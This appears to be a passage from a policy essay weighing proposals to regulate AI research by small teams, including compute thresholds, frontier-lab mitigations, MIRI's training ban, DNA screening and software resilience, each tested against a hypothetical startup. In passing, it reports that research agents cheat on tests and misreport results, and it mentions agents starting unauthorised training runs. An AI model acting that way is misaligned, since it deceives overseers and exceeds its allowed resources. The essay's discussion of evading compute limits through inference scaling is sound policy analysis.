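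In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for ignoring compute and training costs altogether. They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and would benefit if the law exempted them, but their technical argument is good. Developers now build on one another's models, so it is hard to say what any one model cost. For example, DeepSeek made one of its small models by training Meta's Llama on examples of reasoning. The final run probably cost under $1,000, but the total might be close to $1 billion if it included all of both companies' related research. A $100 million threshold could therefore cover or exempt the model, depending on which costs a regulator counts.

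Compliance has fixed costs. If complying with a law takes one full-time employee, that is a fifth of the staff at a five-person startup but 0.02 per cent at a company of 5,000. Revenue is easy to measure, and companies with high revenue can afford lawyers.

But a company's revenue indicates whether it can pay for precautions, not whether it needs them. As in California, a revenue test could exempt a startup with plenty of investors' money. The test's reach also depends on the cut-off, which ranges from $5 million to $550 billion in the bills that Appenzeller and Perault discuss. Their example of a $1,000 training run shows how cheaply someone can copy an advanced ability, which is a reason to worry about companies without revenue. A legislature could count money raised or computing contracts instead, which would impose duties on Mirendil and Recursive but still not on the five-person startup.

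### Plans written for the frontier labs

The best-known proposals on automated AI research say little about small teams. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They want frontier developers to do four things:

- Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do the work.
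- Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- Quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
- Protect their critical software from theft, whether by people or by AI systems.

The startup could adopt simple versions of the first two measures by reading its agents' training code and capping the computing power they can use. It might not know which official to call about a catastrophic risk, and protecting a model that anyone can download would achieve nothing.

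Clymer and colleagues want the last two measures in place before agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with "little compute" and only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. The startup has the people, but "little compute" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. If frontier training uses 10^26 operations, the limit is 10^28, and renting that much compute would cost about $21 billion. The danger they describe could therefore arrive long before a small team could cause it.

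The Institute for Progress makes 23 recommendations, nearly all for the government and the frontier companies. It wants the companies to publish more about how much of their research is automated, and Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks. It supports the disclosure rules in the proposed FRONTIER Act, which include confidential reports on the risks of using models internally. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Representative Trahan, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California.

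Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a more demanding plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a pause in AI development but wants a law to slow it down. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. A separate rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

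Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Häggström finds this absurdly short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Others object to the regulation itself, and Terry reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

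Slowing the labs would not delay the startup, because it uses a model that is already public. It might even help the startup catch up, unless the law also covered the developers of open-weight models. Amodei argues that regulation must be compulsory because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. That is a good argument for covering every company able to do such damage, which in time could include companies much smaller than Anthropic.

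### Banning large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement that would directly affect small teams. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, because they think AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The table shows their proposed limits and how long the startup's 16 H100s would take to reach them.

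| Training compute | Proposed rule | Time on 16 H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | $21,000 |
| Above 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | $210,000 |
| Above 10^24 | Ban on all training | 5 years | $2.1 million |

Magic's $0.5 million model would have needed approval, and DeepSeek could not have trained V4 Pro at all. Fable 5's whole speedrun used about a quarter of the compute that would require approval. Anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

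Other proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two. Miotti and Wasil would let only an international consortium train models above 10^24 operations, and Bilge would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25, a limit 25 times higher than MIRI's. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because, they say, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

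To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in monitored buildings. The startup has exactly 16, too few to require monitoring on their own, but they are presumably in a data centre with thousands of others, so inspectors would be there anyway. The coalition's leading members, at first the United States and China, would fund its regular budget. Scher and colleagues acknowledge larger drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and investors, and powers that a government could abuse.

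The agreement would also restrict research, which could end the startup's project even if every experiment used very little compute. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes optimizers, architectures, data selection and training algorithms. It excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so the startup might still be free to improve its agent loop.

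Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think compute limits would fail without it. They estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, governments would have to lower the 16-GPU limit to about five GPUs after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

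Enforcing the research ban depends partly on few people being able to do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands can, few enough for governments to interview. AI agents could make enforcement harder by letting ordinary programmers run useful training experiments, which would give inspectors many more people to find.

Another way around the limits is to run a small model for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to do equally well. The post's example, from a test of graduate-level science questions, shows a smaller penalty. A model trained with 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match a 10^25 model that used 111,300, or about 14 times as many tokens.

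Thinking for longer also stops helping at some point, and larger models gain more from it on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training limits would still be useful. However, the cost of running models at a given level of ability has fallen about 73-fold a year by one uncertain estimate. At that rate, a 25-fold penalty disappears in

ln 25 / ln 73 ≈ 0.75 years,

or nine months. A team willing to wait could then get the same answers for the original price, provided the smaller model could reach them at all.

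Ruiloba Portilla worries more about a loop in which a model thinks at length to write good solutions, a new model trains on them, and the process repeats. By the earlier estimate for distillation, one round of training on 100,000 solutions takes about 10^20 operations, so the startup could complete 100 rounds before it needed approval. Nobody outside the labs knows how much such a loop can improve models, but cheaper inference makes it easier to try.

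### Protecting the targets

Some measures work without anyone monitoring AI research. Companies that make custom DNA can check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. These checks would affect anyone who turns a computer's design into a biological sample, whichever model they used. They would affect the startup only if it moved into biology.

Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, and the Institute for Progress wants Congress to make screening compulsory. Suppliers would pay for the screening, and legitimate laboratories would face some delays. The rule would fail if customers could order from a country without screening, or if the software missed an unfamiliar sequence. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that some screening tools missed toxins that AI had redesigned, and they helped improve the tools.

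Resilience means making an attack harder to carry out or less damaging when it succeeds. For software, the Institute for Progress proposes Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort that would give defenders AI tools and free computing to find and fix flaws in open-source code. Another project would translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. Taxpayers and AI companies would pay much of the cost. Both projects would protect people from criminals with downloaded models as well as from foreign governments, but would do little for old equipment that nobody updates.

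The Institute for Progress puts the lag of open-weight models at about eight months, longer than Epoch AI's estimate of three. It expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. Restricting the best American models therefore gives defenders some months, which they need to use to fix vulnerabilities. The institute also estimates that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months, so an eight-month lead gives defenders with early access about a threefold advantage.

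Biological defence takes longer. The Institute for Progress recommends spending $80 million a year, about 24 cents per American, on an early-warning system that tests wastewater, travellers and patients for new pathogens. It also recommends stockpiling respirators and keeping spare factory capacity for vaccines and drugs. These measures could not prevent the first infections, but they would also help against natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted if AI-assisted attacks never came.

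Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience is enough, because some attacks may always be cheaper than defending against them, and defenders may be too slow even when they could eventually win. This objection is strong for biology, but its strength for software depends on how quickly people install patches.

### What science and competition could lose

Much of what outsiders know about research agents comes from small-scale work that stricter rules would make harder. Academic teams had to let agents do AI research to learn that the agents cheat on tests and misreport results. Requiring approval for every such project would slow down the people who check the labs' claims. If universities were exempt, independent groups and small companies such as Prime Intellect would still need approval.

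Access rules can also strengthen the companies that write them, because a company that limits its best models to approved customers decides which potential competitors can use them. Clymer and colleagues, who want frontier developers to guard their software closely, acknowledge that wider access could strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. The Institute for Progress also warns against rules that would concentrate power in a few companies.

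*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, raises the problem for whole countries. The US order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 showed allies that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If RUSI is right, strict rules for API models would move some users to models that nobody can monitor.

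RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving some users more access than others, but asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and how someone can appeal. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, wants disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model. A small university group would need a cheap and quick appeal, because it could not afford a long court case over one blocked project.

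### The startup under each proposal

The next table applies the proposals to the five-person startup.

| Proposal | What changes for the startup | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Its cloud company verifies the founders and owners | Any research, under its own name |
| Duties based on tests | It may have to test or report models it modifies | Use an approved model for a harmful purpose |
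| Review of risky projects | It describes its agents' work before they start | Depart from the plan |
| Company-wide rules | Nothing until it grows | Continue as before |
| Amodei's outline | Nothing | Continue as before |
| MIRI's agreement | Its project probably becomes illegal, and inspectors monitor its chips | Improve the loop around an existing model |
| DNA screening | Nothing unless it orders DNA | All research on a computer |
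| Resilience | Nothing, but its targets are harder to attack | Attack whatever nobody has fixed |

Some of these options work well together. Customer identity checks on large GPU rentals, compulsory DNA screening and public money for software repairs would cost the startup almost nothing, and none requires a regulator to understand its research. A voluntary office that advises small teams on dangerous results would also be cheap, and could help with carelessness, which identity checks do not address.

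These cheaper measures would do nothing about acceleration, because the startup could still publish a better training method for every frontier lab to try. Of the proposals here, only a restriction on research itself, such as MIRI's or a strict version of project review, could prevent that. It would also stop much harmless and useful work, since nobody can reliably predict which small experiment will matter. A government unwilling to restrict research would have to rely on limits at the labs, where a new method would be used to train a much more capable model.
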